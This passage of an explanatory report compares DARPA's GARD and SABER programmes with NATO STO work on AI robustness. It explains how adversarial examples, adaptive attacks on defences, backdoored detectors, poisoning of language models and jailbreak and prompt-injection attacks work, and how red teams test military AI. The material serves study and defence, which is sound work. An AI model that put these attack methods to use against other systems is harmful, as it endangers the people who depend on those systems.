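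The fifth is how to judge AI scientists that know more than the people checking them. XAI's experiments usually needed a right answer, such as whether a patient had a collapsed lung, to tell whether explanations improved decisions. Turek was already asking in 2021 how to evaluate decisions that have no right answer. He proposed comparing an AI system's pattern of choices with those of trusted human decision-makers. That comparison wouldn't be enough to judge a scientific discovery that no human would have made, so DARPA now wants ways to test the evaluators too, including AI systems that act as judges.

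The guide's call for "rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks" revives the idea of common tests, which XAI dropped. A useful test would give military analysts the same cases with and without explanations, include some faulty AI answers without telling the analysts, and repeat the exercise weeks later under worse conditions. DARPA could pay for the software and the experiment. The STO could help recruit analysts from several countries, whose training and equipment differ, and test whether an explanation that works for one country's staff also works for another's.

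## What did each learn about defending a model against deception?

DARPA's GARD programme helped pay for defences that recovered much of the performance lost to particular attacks, but nobody has yet built one that works against all the kinds of attack GARD set out to cover. NATO's researchers concentrated on how a government can tell whether a model it bought had already been tampered with, though they have published little experimental work on this question. GARD's teams could choose to leave it out.

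### An attack is a search

The drone's classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the highest. During training, software compares the scores with the true label, *y*, and calculates a loss, *L*. The loss is near zero if the model is confidently right and large if it is confidently wrong. Training adjusts the model to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the picture to make the loss large:

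maximise *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) over every *x*′ within ε of *x*.

As before, *x*′ is the altered picture and ε is the most that any pixel value may change, but *f*(*x*′) is now the model's full set of scores instead of a single label.

Tiny changes to a picture can have a large effect because it contains so many numbers. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each of the 120,000 values in a small photograph by a weight, adds up the results and reports a launcher if the total is above zero. Each weight is either 0.00001 or -0.00001. Random noise that moves each value up or down by 8 mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the total by about 0.03. An attacker who knows the weights can move each value by 8 in the direction that lowers the total, which shifts it by 9.6, about 350 times as much.

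Real networks are more complicated than a simple sum, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2015) argued that they behave enough like one to have this weakness. The arithmetic also supports DARPA's reason for excluding random noise from GARD.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the training process. It aims to

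minimise, over the model's settings θ, the average of [ max *L*(*f*θ(*x*′), *y*) ],

where the maximum again covers every *x*′ within ε of *x*, and the average covers all the training pictures. For each picture, the software searches for the altered version that the current model handles worst, then adjusts the model to handle that version better. It goes through the whole collection many times.

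*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2018) tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. An ordinary network labelled 95.2% of the test pictures correctly, but only 3.5% after an attack with an ε of 8. An adversarially trained network labelled 45.8% correctly under attack, but its accuracy without an attack was 87.3%, about eight percentage points lower than the ordinary network's. Adversarial training was also slow, because every round included a search with several steps.

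DARPA's 2019 call named adversarial training as an example of the existing defences GARD's teams had to beat. On these figures, it already recovered 46% of the lost accuracy, above GARD's Phase 1 target of 30%. Phase 3 required a new defence for images to recover more than three times as much accuracy as the existing one, which was impossible on this test because even a perfect defence would have recovered only 2.2 times as much. The target made more sense for larger photographs, on which adversarial training worked less well.

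The 45.8% is a ceiling, because it is the share of pictures the model still classified correctly under one attack, and a better attack might fool it on more of them. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) later cut the figure to about 44%, so this defence has held up well, unlike most others.

### Proving that no small change works

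A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the answer, whatever attack somebody invents. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) made this practical for large networks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method works in three steps:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every pixel value in each copy.
2. Run the classifier on all the copies.
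3. Answer with the label that comes up most often.

Moving the original picture slightly also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds still mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. If the winning label comes up with probability *pA* and the runner-up with probability *pB*, no change smaller than

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*))

can alter the answer. The standard deviation σ sets the strength of the noise, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle.

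Suppose σ is 0.5, and the model labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "launcher" and 10% "truck". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so *R* is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

That guarantee covers only small changes to the picture. *R* limits the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. If an attacker spreads a total change of 0.64 evenly over 120,000 values, each can change by less than half a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. If the attacker concentrates it on a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, each value in the patch can change by about nine steps. A bright sticker on a truck's roof changes its pixels by far more than that, so the proof doesn't cover it.

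Adding more noise doesn't necessarily strengthen the guarantee, because the classifier also has to recognise the vehicle through the noise. The table shows three made-up cases.

| Noise, σ | Share of copies labelled "launcher" | Share labelled "truck" | Guaranteed radius, *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99% | 1% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 60% | 40% | 0.25 |

Nobody knows the exact probabilities, so the software estimates them. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a one-in-a-thousand chance that a certificate was wrong. A computer that processes 100 copies a second would need almost 17 minutes to certify one picture. Even if every copy received the same label, the radius for a σ of 0.5 would be only about 1.9.

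On ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection than CIFAR-10, the method correctly labelled and certified 49% of pictures against any total change below 0.5. The true share that can withstand such changes may be higher, since some of the other pictures may be safe even though the method couldn't prove it. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini and colleagues (2022) raised the certified figure to 71% by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, the type of software that generates pictures, before classifying it.

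The original smoothing method appeared in the same month as GARD's call for proposals, so it was not a result of the program. Madry and colleagues' work came earlier.

### What GARD wanted to add

GARD was new in the range of attacks its theory, defences and tests were meant to cover. DARPA listed the conditions the defences might face, and the main ones combine into many different cases.

| Condition | Variants |
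|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | The whole model; only its answers to queries; almost nothing |
| When the attack happens | While the model is training; while it is in use |
| Where the attack happens | In the digital file; in the physical world |
| What the model receives | Still images; sound; video |

These variants allow up to 36 combinations, not counting the different ways to alter an input. Most research at the time covered only one combination, in which an attacker with full knowledge changes a still image that is already in the computer.

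An attacker who knows almost nothing about a model can build a substitute, find an input that fools it, and hope the same input fools the real one. DARPA pointed out that such attacks defeat any defence that relies only on keeping the model secret. This matters to armed forces because they often rely on secrecy, and an enemy can train its own truck classifier on public photographs.

The theory teams could work on measures of vulnerability, its causes, what defence requires, or whether a given situation was defensible at all. For example, if a truck and a launcher differ by only a few pixels when seen from high altitude, an attacker can make one look like the other with a very small change. No training method will help much, so the commander needs a better camera or a second sensor. DARPA acknowledged recent theoretical work suggesting that some attacks on deep networks were inevitable.

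The call also favoured active defences. In later phases, a system could choose what data to collect next. A drone, for example, might circle a suspicious vehicle and photograph it from another side, because a pattern that fools the classifier from above may not fool it from an angle. DARPA accepted detecting an attack as part of a defence but refused to fund work on detection alone, since a drone that detects an attack still has to identify the vehicle.

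### GARD's public tools

DARPA (2021) released a set of tools from researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research. By then Bruce Draper had replaced Hava Siegelmann as programme manager. Draper compared the release to cryptography, where researchers publish their methods and invite others to break them.

In **Armory**, the testbed, a researcher supplies a model with its defence and chooses a scenario. Another laboratory can then repeat the test exactly or change one part of it. These checks matter because a defence often looks good only under the conditions its inventors chose.

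**The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)** is a software library of attacks and defences, including many of the attacks Armory runs. It covers four threats: fooling a model in use, poisoning its training data, copying the model through repeated queries, and extracting information about the data it learned from. The last two were outside GARD's scope, so ART covers more than the programme studied. DARPA notes that ART began outside GARD, and the programme paid to develop it further.

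*APRICOT* (Braunegg et al., 2020) presents a dataset for testing physical attacks on object detectors. It contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, taken from various distances and angles and in different light. Each patch was meant to make a detector report something that wasn't there. The researchers found it very hard to keep a patch effective in uncontrolled conditions, but some still worked, occasionally even on detectors they weren't designed for. Other teams can use the photographs to test a defence against real patches without printing their own.

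The Google Research Self-Study repository contains defences that are broken on purpose, each based on a common idea that seems sensible but fails. Researchers practise on these "test dummies" before evaluating their own work. According to DARPA, people often expected a defence to work against a range of attacks, then found that it couldn't withstand even minor variations.

The self-study repository may be the most revealing of the four, because it suggests that by 2021 GARD's researchers thought the field needed to get better at testing defences as much as it needed new ones.

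### What GARD-funded experiments found

DARPA's summary of the programme lists these tools but gives no scores against GARD's numerical targets. The results are scattered across papers whose acknowledgements name GARD, often alongside other funders, so DARPA paid for only part of some of the work.

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence against patches for object detectors. A network marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. The software then fills out the marked area to a plausible patch shape and covers it before passing the picture to the detector. The researchers tested the defence on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, using average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds objects accurately with few false alarms.

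The detector scored 49.0 without an attack. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels cut the score to 14.4, and the defence raised it to 45.0. That recovers 88% of the loss, which is above GARD's Phase 2 target of 70% but below its Phase 3 target of 95%. The comparison with these targets is approximate because GARD's formula used accuracy and its official tests had their own scenarios. The defence did not lower the score on normal pictures, and much of its benefit remained when attacks were designed with knowledge of the defence.

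The team also tested the defence on the photographs in APRICOT, where it cut the share of patches that achieved their intended effect from about 8% to about 2%. This is a useful reduction, but more than nine in ten of the printed patches failed even without a defence. Against an undefended detector, an enemy with one patched truck would usually fail to get it through, while an enemy with a hundred might get eight through.

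Levine and Feizi (2020) went further in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* and proved that some pictures were safe from any patch of a given size. Their classifier looks at one narrow vertical band of the picture at a time and counts the results as votes. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide, so it has 32 overlapping bands. If each band is four pixels wide, a patch five pixels wide can touch at most eight of them.

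If "launcher" wins by 25 votes to 7 and a patch can affect only eight votes, changing all eight would still leave "launcher" ahead by 17 to 15. No patch of that size can therefore alter the result, whatever its pattern. Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of the test pictures against patches of five by five pixels, compared with 30.3% for the best earlier method. Their classifier was 83.8% accurate on pictures without a patch.

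This is one of the clearest GARD-funded advances, because a cleverer attack can't invalidate the proof. But the proof covers only one patch of a known maximum size, and an enemy can use a bigger one.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021) addressed GARD's main aim most directly in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a model against any change that would look small to a person, as estimated by another neural network, instead of limiting the change to each pixel. They then tested it with attacks not used in training, including warping the picture and shifting its colours. They counted a picture as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack.

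On CIFAR-10, a network trained in the usual way against small pixel changes scored about 1% on this stricter test, in which an attacker could choose the type of attack. The best version of the new method scored about 28%, which is still too low for a commander to use. The model's accuracy without any attack also fell to about 72%.

The programme also funded research into whether the attacks were as dangerous as they seemed. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) put published poisoning attacks through the same tests in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*. They found that small changes in the set-up greatly affected success rates and that existing attacks might not work in realistic conditions, so weak testing had made attacks as well as defences look more effective than they were.

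### Why published defences keep failing

Many defences clean up the input before the model sees it. If *D* is the cleaning step, the protected model calculates *f*(*D*(*x*′)). An attacker who ignores *D* searches for a picture that fools *f*, but *D* then removes the effect, so the defence looks excellent. An adaptive attacker includes *D* in the search and maximises *L*(*f*(*D*(*x*′)), *y*), so that the change survives cleaning.

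Testing a defence with attacks designed to beat it is a simple principle, but researchers often apply it badly to their own work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences. Most of the inventors had tried to test their defences with such adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13. No single method worked against every defence, and they concluded that researchers would have to tailor each attack by hand.

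The pattern has continued since GARD's research ended. One later defence, which combined a network's judgements of the same picture at several resolutions, had done well against several of the strongest standard attacks. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used adaptive attacks with an ε of 8 to cut its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

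AI is starting to tailor attacks to their targets. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to break defences without human help. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as teaching exercises but only 13% of those taken from real research code. An agent based on a different model broke 21% of the real ones. Those models are well out of date, and current ones would probably do better. GARD's rule that defences only had to face published attacks looks weaker if an enemy can use software to invent an attack for each target.

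### NATO's question about bought models

*Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare* won its prize in 2021 at IST-190, the STO's symposium on AI, machine learning and big data for hybrid military operations. Its ten authors, from several nations, complained that plenty of projects studied how to manipulate machine learning systems, but too few studied how to make them more robust. They thought improving robustness might require fundamental changes to training, testing and validation.

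Their main example is a missile detector that someone has trained to ignore one type of missile. They asked whether such a flaw could stay hidden because the model is too large and complex for the customer to inspect. The attacker poisons the training data instead of the software, so there is no suspicious line of code to find.

A customer could easily miss the tampering. Suppose a defence ministry tests the detector on 10,000 pictures, with 200 of each of 50 missile types, and an untampered detector would find 95% of the missiles. If the tampered one misses every missile of one type, its overall score falls only to 93.1%, which looks like an ordinary difference between products. Breaking the score down by type would expose the problem. But if the detector instead ignores any missile with a certain painted mark, and no test picture shows the mark, its score won't fall at all.

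The paper proposed research on how someone could plant such a flaw, how developers could train models without one, and what documents a supplier should give the customer. It also called for making data from military sensors hard to predict, so that an enemy couldn't prepare convincing fakes. This is close to GARD's idea of a defender who chooses where to look next, although the paper started from the problem of false data rather than altered pictures.

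Later evidence has made the worry about training data more serious. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a harmless hidden trigger in language models of several sizes. About 250 poisoned documents were enough each time, even though the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. An attacker may not need to control any fixed share of the training data, and an enormous dataset doesn't by itself make a supplier safe.

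The abstract of *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare* describes a research task group's plan and reports no attack, trained model or measurement. The group was almost certainly IST-169, which worked on robustness and accountability in machine learning systems. Under the STO's numbering, its final report is STO-TR-IST-169. The paper contributes a clear statement of the problem facing a buyer who must defend a model someone else trained. Most academic work at the time assumed that the defender had trained the model.

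### IST-163 and deep learning for cyber defence

IST-163 studied how deep learning could protect computer networks, which is a different problem from protecting deep learning from attack. The two overlap in practice because, when a model monitors a network for intruders, an intruder has good reason to disguise malicious traffic as normal.

The limit here is that the altered file must still run and do its damage. A small ε for each value means little, because an intruder doesn't care whether the file looks the same to a person. The search therefore covers every file that works, even one very different from the original. Neither smoothing nor ordinary adversarial training deals with that directly.

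NATO STO's *STO-TR-IST-163 Deep Machine Learning for Cyber Defense* summarizes the group's work from 2018 to 2022, which aimed mainly to bring together what NATO countries knew. The members compared civilian and military needs, looked for gaps, and checked current practice against guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also discussed how allies could share data, methods and models.

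According to NATO STO's summary, the group's findings concern the limits of current techniques and the challenges that remain before armed forces can adopt civilian technology. The summary mentions practical implementations but no experiment by the group, and it doesn't recommend a particular defence. A ministry could use such a report to decide what to ask a supplier, but not to find out how often an intruder would get past the supplier's product.

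Sharing data is the part of IST-163's work that one country couldn't do alone. Data on attacks against one ally's networks could help train another ally's model. But using data from many sources also gives an attacker more places to insert poisoned examples, which could make the model easier to corrupt. The concerns of IST-163 and the 2021 prize paper overlap on this risk, and a joint experiment on shared, partly poisoned data would have been valuable.

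National laboratories have continued the survey work. *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* (2024), from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, reviewed published defences and arranged them in a framework to find trends across the field. It builds on an earlier TNO overview of attacks on AI in cyber security. Such reviews help engineers choose which defences to try, but if a defence's inventors tested it badly, a reviewer who doesn't repeat the test may pass on an inflated figure.

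IST-221, the STO's current task group on the subject, could learn a lot by having members exchange defended models and attack each other's, since none would have a reason to go easy on another country's design.

### Did GARD get its general defence?

Defences against small pixel changes, the oldest problem in the field, have improved steadily. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8. The gain over Madry and colleagues' result came largely from bigger models and far more training data, much of it artificial. They estimated that with more computing power, accuracy would rise only slowly and level off near 90%.

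People also seem to label only about 90% of attacked pictures correctly, because some attacks change a small photograph so much that its original label no longer fits. GARD's Phase 3 target works out at about 90% on this test, so DARPA was in effect asking for models to match human performance within four years. The best models are still well below that target.

Results are much worse if the attacker can choose the type of change. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai et al., 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. The models had improved on average, but all of them did worse than random guessing against the worst attack. Some of those attacks were strong enough to make the pictures hard for people too, so the result depends partly on where the researchers set the limits. The benchmark is still the most direct published test of the kind of general protection GARD was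 meant to develop.

Language models have the same problem, but it is harder to measure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that the model reads. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Text has no equivalent of ε, so it is hard to define the set of attacks that a proof would have to cover.

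On the published evidence, GARD therefore missed its central aim. It did better on evaluation, producing public tools and a stricter standard for what counts as a test, and it made real progress against patches. Its theory teams studied why models are vulnerable, but the field still has no accepted theory that engineers can use to predict which attacks a given model will withstand.

A supporter of the programme could fairly answer that DARPA chose the problem because it was hard, and that GARD's physical experiments made the threat look less alarming than its digital ones had. An enemy who has to print a patch, fix it to a truck and depend on good light is much weaker than one who can edit the drone's files. That argument holds only while attacks in the field remain unreliable, and GARD, which excluded military systems and datasets, wasn't designed to measure how unreliable they are.

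## How does each test whether a system can be attacked in the field?

DARPA is paying contractors to help attack a self-driving ground vehicle and a drone in outdoor exercises, to measure how much the attacks reduce their performance. NATO's experts have instead adapted a public catalogue of known attacks and exchanged papers. Neither has yet published a figure for how often an attack on a military AI system succeeds outside the laboratory.

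### Why a laboratory attack may fail outdoors

Laboratory researchers usually know a model's internal settings and control exactly what it receives, but an enemy may be able to do neither. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the call for proposals for its field-testing programme, points out that most studies do not address how an attacker would gain this knowledge or control. Someone who wanted to hide a missile launcher from the drone would have to steal its classifier, build a substitute or design the attack without either. The attack would then have to reach the drone through its surroundings, its sensors or a computer network.

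Weather and movement make attacks harder in the field. A printed pattern looks different when the sun moves or the drone changes height, and the camera's processing alters it further. A pattern made for a camera may also have no effect on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses.

Suppose a pattern hides the launcher in 80% of pictures, and the drone takes ten pictures as it circles. If one correct label raises the alarm and the pictures are independent, the pattern works in all ten only 11% of the time. The attacker's real odds would be better, because pictures taken a second apart share the same light and almost the same angle. The same rule would also raise false alarms for 40% of ordinary trucks, given the classifier's 5% error rate on them and ten independent pictures. To reduce these, the drone's designers would probably require several pictures to agree, which would make the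 attack somewhat easier.

DARPA treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can do. That is reasonable for attacks on the model alone, but a whole system has more places to attack. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, lists the surroundings, the sensors, the training data and the links between components. The danger in the field could therefore be smaller or larger than laboratory work suggests. DARPA calls the risks "largely unknown" on its programme page, *SABER*.

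### One red team, two machines

DARPA published the SABER call on 12 March 2025. In its slides for applicants, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) hypothesized that a red team with the latest tools for attacking AI can assess battlefield systems better than a team without them. The US military has an established procedure for testing cyber security under realistic conditions, but Bastian's slides show no equivalent for AI, and no suitable test sites or rules for certifying the testers.

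Three groups take part:

- Contractors develop attack techniques, and one of them combines the techniques into a single toolkit.
- Teams that already have a suitable vehicle or drone provide it and support the tests.
- A government team, which may include national laboratories and other federally backed research centres, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and evaluates the results.

SABER's contractors and government team together form the red team. DARPA told applicants in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that a narrow speciality was fine because it would assemble the full team itself. GARD's contractors competed with rival defences, whereas SABER's have to make their work fit together. SABER also separates the roles less strictly than GARD did, since the government team both carries out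 the attacks and judges how well they worked.

The techniques are of four kinds: changes to the physical surroundings, manipulation of the model's inputs or training, intrusion into computer networks, and electronic interference with sensors. The red team can combine them; for example, a network intrusion might reveal something about the model that makes a physical attack more effective.

Every attack in SABER has to work through the AI. Taking over a vehicle's steering directly is out of scope, even if it would be easier. This rule lets DARPA isolate the risk that the AI adds. But a real enemy would choose whatever was easiest to attack, and a commander can't learn from SABER whether the AI is the weakest part of the vehicle.

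The ground vehicle, which comes first, has to cross terrain to a set destination, probably using ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite positioning, lidar and radar. The red team tries to reduce its average speed. The drone, a small helicopter-type aircraft, probably has only ordinary and thermal cameras. It flies reconnaissance or strike missions, and the red team tries to make more of them fail. The drone's developers are adding AI so that it can finish a mission if jamming cuts it off from its human operator. An enemy who could both jam the link and fool the AI would defeat the human control and its backup.

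DARPA expects systems like these to be ready for use within one to three years. Both rely on models that interpret sensor data. The agency excluded generative AI from SABER, so the program won't show how well a military chatbot or AI agent resists attack. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already testing generative models but paying little attention to older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems.

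The two machines differ in how they move, what lights the scene and how predictable their routes are. According to Bastian's slides, attack procedures developed on both should also apply to new systems. Two machines are weak evidence for that, especially since a new system may have different sensors and combine them differently.

### How much the attackers know

DARPA plans to vary what the red team knows about each machine. Its answers to applicants name four levels without defining them, but the first three have common meanings:

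| Level | What the attackers have |
|---|---|
| White-box | Full knowledge of the model |
| Gray-box | Partial knowledge |
| Black-box | Only the model's answers to inputs they choose |
| Hidden-box | Apparently not even those answers |

SABER's most useful comparison could be between hidden-box and white-box attackers. If hidden-box attackers slowed the vehicle almost as much as white-box attackers did, keeping the model secret would offer little protection. If only the white-box attackers succeeded, it would be worth spending a lot to protect the model from theft.

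In its call, DARPA promised the red team no passwords, no access planted in advance and no copy of the model, but in later answers it offered general information about each machine and perhaps a stand-in to practise on. The agency kept other parts of the exercise realistic by not guaranteeing that a machine's owners would train their model on data the red team had corrupted, and by planning to test how well an attack can escape notice.

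### The timetable

SABER has a single phase of 24 months. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week, in months one, three, six and nine. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment to set a baseline. It adds the contractors' new techniques in the other three. DARPA told applicants to budget for four trips to Seattle and four to the military academy at West Point, New York.

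The agency planned to start in early November 2025, but two of the contracts are dated 1 February 2026. The last column of the table assumes the 24 months began on that date.

| Stage | Programme months | As planned | With a February 2026 start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1–4 | November 2025 – February 2026 | February – May 2026 |
| Ground vehicle exercise | 5–13 | March – November 2026 | June 2026 – February 2027 |
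| Drone exercise | 14–22 | December 2026 – August 2027 | March – November 2027 |
| Wrap-up | 23–24 | September – October 2027 | December 2027 – January 2028 |

On the later timetable, the red team would have finished three of the four ground experiments by the end of November 2026. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results by early December.

### How DARPA scores an attack

DARPA measures the red team with one number:

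score = 1 / (θ*P* × *P* + θ*T* × *T* + θ*C* × *C*),

where

- *P* is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance
- *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1
- the three θs are weights that add up to one and reflect what matters in that exercise.

An attack scores higher if it is more damaging, faster or cheaper. DARPA expects the score to exceed the baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

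Suppose the vehicle normally averages 20 km/h, and the weights are one half for performance and one quarter each for time and cost. The table shows two made-up ways to achieve the 40% rise.

| | Speed under attack | *P* | *T* | *C* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 16 km/h | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| More damaging attack | 6.9 km/h | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.75 |
| Faster, cheaper attack | 16 km/h | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.75 |

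The red team could thus meet DARPA's final target without slowing the vehicle any more than it did at the start. This makes some sense, because an enemy can use an attack more often if it takes fewer resources. But a commander planning a supply run needs to know whether the trucks will travel at 16 km/h or 7, which can't be worked out from the score alone.

The formula for the drone's score on Bastian's slide also gives weaker attacks better scores. It defines *P* as the rate of failed missions divided by the rate of successful ones. Suppose the drone normally completes 90% of its missions and an attack cuts that to 45%. The slide's *P* is 55/90, or 0.61. A weaker attack that left the drone completing 80% would have a *P* of 20/90, or 0.22, which is a better score. The call's definition gives 0.50 and 0.89, so the stronger attack scores better, and DARPA presumably means to use that definition.

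These targets measure progress in attacking, and DARPA told applicants that SABER "is not interested in defense". The machines' owners will receive feedback but are responsible for any repairs. DARPA eventually wants software that recommends which attack techniques to try on a given system, so that testers don't have to pick them at random.

### Three contracts

Three SABER contracts are public. BAE Systems' $3.9 million award pays the company's actual costs instead of a fixed price because there was little or no earlier data to estimate the effort from, according to SAM Daily's notice, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). The US arms company Lockheed Martin won $4.7 million, according to the contract database BidPulsar.

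In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to work on attacks in the physical world, with Scientific Systems Company as a partner on autonomous vehicles. Kitware also assembled the toolkit of explanation methods from DARPA's earlier XAI program, so the new work benefits from some of DARPA's past investment in people.

The three contracts total about $12.6 million, roughly 11 times the middle estimate for a NATO task group. This total excludes the costs of the government team and the machines' owners.

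### NATO's exploratory team

NATO's STO started an exploratory team on AI security in March 2023, led by Christina Liaghati and Keith Manville of MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Trifiletti reports in *NATO Leverages MITRE's AI Expertise* that a colleague on the STO's information systems panel helped propose this team and another on speeding up AI adoption. More than ten countries and NATO bodies backed the two proposals, although an exploratory team needs only two nations.

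The security team built its work around ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE began the catalogue around 2020 with Microsoft and about a dozen other companies, and modelled it on its older catalogue of ordinary cyber attacks. ATLAS lists the attacker's aims at each stage of an attack, the techniques used to achieve them, and possible countermeasures. According to DAU, the US defence department's training university for procurement staff, ATLAS draws on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams.

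In one of ATLAS's cases, two people in Shanghai exploited the facial recognition in a tax authority's system and took $77 million over two and a half years. Liaghati used the case in DefenseScoop's *NATO taps MITRE to lead AI adoption and assurance 'exploratory teams'* to show how ATLAS lays out an attack step by step. The case also shows that attackers can defeat an AI system in daily use without a government's resources or a laboratory.

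The NATO team chose several ways the alliance uses AI and matched them with attacks that had already happened in industry or government. For a drone, this might lead planners to ask who can alter the training photographs, where the supplier stores the model, and what happens if a sensor fails.

Their first priority was a safer way to share warnings. Liaghati told DefenseScoop that executives at Microsoft and Google had complained that they couldn't just call a rival about a weakness that probably affected both companies. Governments have the same difficulty, and official secrecy adds to it. MITRE proposed to collect reports in confidence, remove the names and pass on the lessons, as it already did for aviation safety.

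Liaghati hoped the team would grow into a three-year task group. MITRE doesn't seem to have gone on to lead such a group, and the team doesn't appear to have published a report. IST-221, the task group on adversarial attacks, began in 2024 and covers related topics, but there is no public evidence that it grew out of the exploratory team. NATO intended to use the team's findings when it updated its AI strategy, so some of the work may have gone into internal advice.

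MITRE (2025) planned to share anonymised accounts of attacks and failures, and to help red teams use ATLAS to plan their tests. MITRE has since added new cases to the catalogue and a filter for how mature each technique is. The contributors that MITRE (2026) thanked after the April 2026 updates include banks, security companies and a hospital group. These organisations know a lot about fraud and office networks but probably much less about a drone flying through smoke, so military users still have to continue the NATO team's work of adapting ATLAS to military systems.

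### The symposium in Virginia

The STO returned to the subject in October 2025 with IST-210, a symposium in McLean, Virginia, on AI security and assurance for military systems. Concurrent Technologies Corporation (2025), an American research company, reports that the organisers received 60 abstracts and accepted 30 for a paper or presentation. Each of the 23 full papers that followed had at least two independent reviews.

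The best paper award went to the company's Dave Saranchak for an automated way to assess model inversion, an attack that uses a model to recover information about its training data. An enemy who captured the drone might be able to work out from its classifier what the training photographs showed, and so which vehicles the drone's owners had photographed. SABER's scores don't capture this harm, because the drone could expose that information and still complete every mission.

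The visual analytics paper on monitoring AI from an operations centre came from the same symposium. Longer versions of selected papers were to follow in a journal issue. The topics in its call, NATO S&T Journal's *AISAMS26*, include adversarial AI, risk assessment, disinformation, certification, law and the security of systems that allies use together. The five guest editors work in the United States, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands. One, Diane Kotras, helped lead the 2023 exploratory team on AI adoption.

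The NATO S&T Journal asked invited authors for substantial revisions, such as new experiments or a deeper analysis of robustness. Final manuscripts were due in June 2026 and publication was due in the autumn, but the issue doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. The symposium has no published joint conclusions either, so its main public results for now are individual papers.

### What a catalogue and an exercise can establish

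One well-documented case in a catalogue is enough to show that an attack is possible and how its steps fit together. A catalogue can also cover far more kinds of system than any exercise, and it can include kinds of failure that no tester would have thought to try.

ATLAS can't show how likely an attack is to succeed. It includes the Shanghai case because the attack worked for a long time and was then discovered. Nobody knows how many people tried something similar and failed, or succeeded and were never caught. Companies have good reasons to keep their failures quiet, and armed forces have even better ones. The number of entries for each kind of attack would therefore depend more on who reports attacks than on how common that kind is.

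An exercise can compare how fast the same vehicle crosses the same ground with and without an attack. The difference in speed is good evidence of the attack's effect. Repeating the runs in rain, or giving the attackers less information, shows whether that effect depends on the weather or on what the attackers know.

Exercises are much weaker at showing that a system is safe. Suppose the red team attacks the drone on 20 missions and fails every time. Even if the missions are independent, the attack's true success rate could be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. That figure covers only the attacks the team tried, with the skill and time it had. An enemy may have years to prepare, and the results may not hold after the model is retrained.

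A red team could use the catalogue to check for known kinds of attack it had overlooked, and the catalogue's editors could use an exercise to learn which entries work on military vehicles. The STO has also worked with forecasts, which are useful for deciding what to test but don't test a system themselves. Its Office of the Chief Scientist and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, studied how adversaries might counter allied AI and concluded that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for human error and miscalculation.

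### Who may see the findings

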